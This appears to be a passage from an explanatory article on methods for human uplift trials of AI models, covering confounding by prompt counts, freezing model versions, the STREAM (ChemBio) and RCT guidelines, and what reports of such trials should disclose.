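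Suppose the stronger half of the participants would score 70 without AI and the weaker half would score 40. AI adds 10 points for everyone. The strong participants send 5 prompts each because they need little help, and the weak ones send 25.

| | Without AI | With AI | Prompts sent with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong participants | 70 | 80 | 5 |
| Weak participants | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| Average | 55 | 65 | 15 |

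Comparing 65 with 55 gives the correct uplift of 10 points. An analyst who compares only the heavy users with the control group (50 with 55) will conclude that heavy use of AI lowers scores by 5 points.

A regression that adjusts for the number of prompts gives an even worse estimate. Among people with AI, each extra prompt is associated with a score 1.5 points lower, so the regression predicts that someone with AI who sent no prompts would score 87.5. Subtracting the control group's 55 gives an estimated uplift of 32.5 points. The number of prompts is a poor measure of AI use in this example because it mostly reflects who was struggling.

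*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that collecting baseline data after random assignment introduces bias, so it asks researchers to record AI literacy, previous use of AI tools and performance on a practice task beforehand. The main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, including people who didn't follow the instructions, with an estimate for those who did as a secondary check. Researchers can use prompt counts and transcripts to help explain a result, but not to correct it.

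### Freezing the model

The supplier can stop a model from changing during a trial by guaranteeing access to a fixed version. Paskov and colleagues also suggest that suppliers label each version and configuration, and give researchers secure access to versions they don't offer to the public. The guarantee needs to cover safety filters, hidden instructions and tools as well as the model, because a change to any of them can alter the answers people get.

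This remedy depends on the supplier's cooperation, and independent researchers may have little power to demand it. Without a guarantee, they can send the model the same prompts every day and look for changes in the answers, which may reveal an update but won't reverse it.

Operators will still learn over an eight-week trial even if the model is frozen, so their scores may rise. The frozen version may also be out of date by the time the results appear. But freezing makes clear which model the results describe, and a later evaluator needs to know that before replaying prompts or running a new trial.

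### What the standards ask for

Readers can apply these checks only if researchers publish enough detail. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or made a detailed plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial for Claude 4, whose value it says may be limited if outsiders can't scrutinise the method.

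The 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* cover benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with several experts. The experts said results depend heavily on participants' proficiency with AI. Many had seen people use AI less than expected, but some had seen people rely on it so much that they forgot they could also search the internet.

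The appendix advises giving AI training to both groups, in case the training also teaches some biology. This may not fully solve the problem, because someone who knows more biology may also get more out of the model.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* treats elicitation as partly a matter of what the researchers provide. People who can use several models can have one check another's work, but the result then says less about any single model. Safeguards may reduce what participants get, and an awkward interface may discourage them from using the AI at all. The appendix asks evaluators to disclose:

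- what AI training they gave
- participants' previous experience with AI
- which models participants could use
- whether safeguards were on
- any extra tools or software

This is a useful minimum, but previous experience is a weak substitute for a measure of skill.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is more demanding. It asks researchers to define their population by domain expertise and AI literacy, choose subgroups in advance, and check whether differences in AI use, learning during the trial or changes to the system affect the result. It calls AI literacy and domain expertise the strongest expected moderators of AI's effects, but this is more a prediction than an established finding. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies.

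Its strict p-value threshold also suits some trials better than others. A company selling a product is sensible to use it, because it guards against false claims that AI helps. In a test for dangerous uplift, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, and a stricter threshold makes that more likely unless the trial is much larger.

None of the 33 guidelines calls for a model-alone score on the trial's tasks, so a team could follow them all and still leave a small uplift unexplained. *Position*, a paper on comparisons between people and models, offers a separate checklist for people's scores without AI and uses it to review 115 human baselines.

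Romero-Severson and colleagues disagree with the emphasis on large samples. After their pilot study at Los Alamos, they concluded that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. They argue that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Description is often the best way to find out whether the person or the model made a mistake. But a decision like Anthropic's on whether to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards also depends on how large the uplift is and how uncertain the estimate is.

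### What a report has to state

The left column below lists what a reader needs to judge the operator and the model separately. The right column applies these items to the Active Site trial.

| What the report should state | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Whether the result is about typical or skilled users | Novices, with a warning not to treat the result as a worst case |
| Operators' domain skill, and the score of comparable people without the model | A survey of biology experience, and results for the internet group |
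| AI-use skill before random assignment, and any training | Previous experience with language models, and a four-hour course for everyone before assignment |
| Exact models, tools and safeguards, and any changes during the trial | A choice of current models from three companies, without safety classifiers |
| What the comparison group could use, and how the researchers enforced it | Ordinary online resources, with language models blocked on devices and across the network |
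| How operators used the model | Prompt counts, amounts of text and transcripts, with some gaps in the records of uploaded images |
| The model-alone score, or a skilled user's score where the model can't do the task alone | None for the laboratory tasks |

The paper describes the operators' backgrounds and training well, though it covers their experience with AI more than their skill. It provides much less evidence about the models. Participants could switch between models or use several at once, so the result describes access to the whole set. A developer deciding whether to release one of those models couldn't tell from the group results how much that model had contributed.
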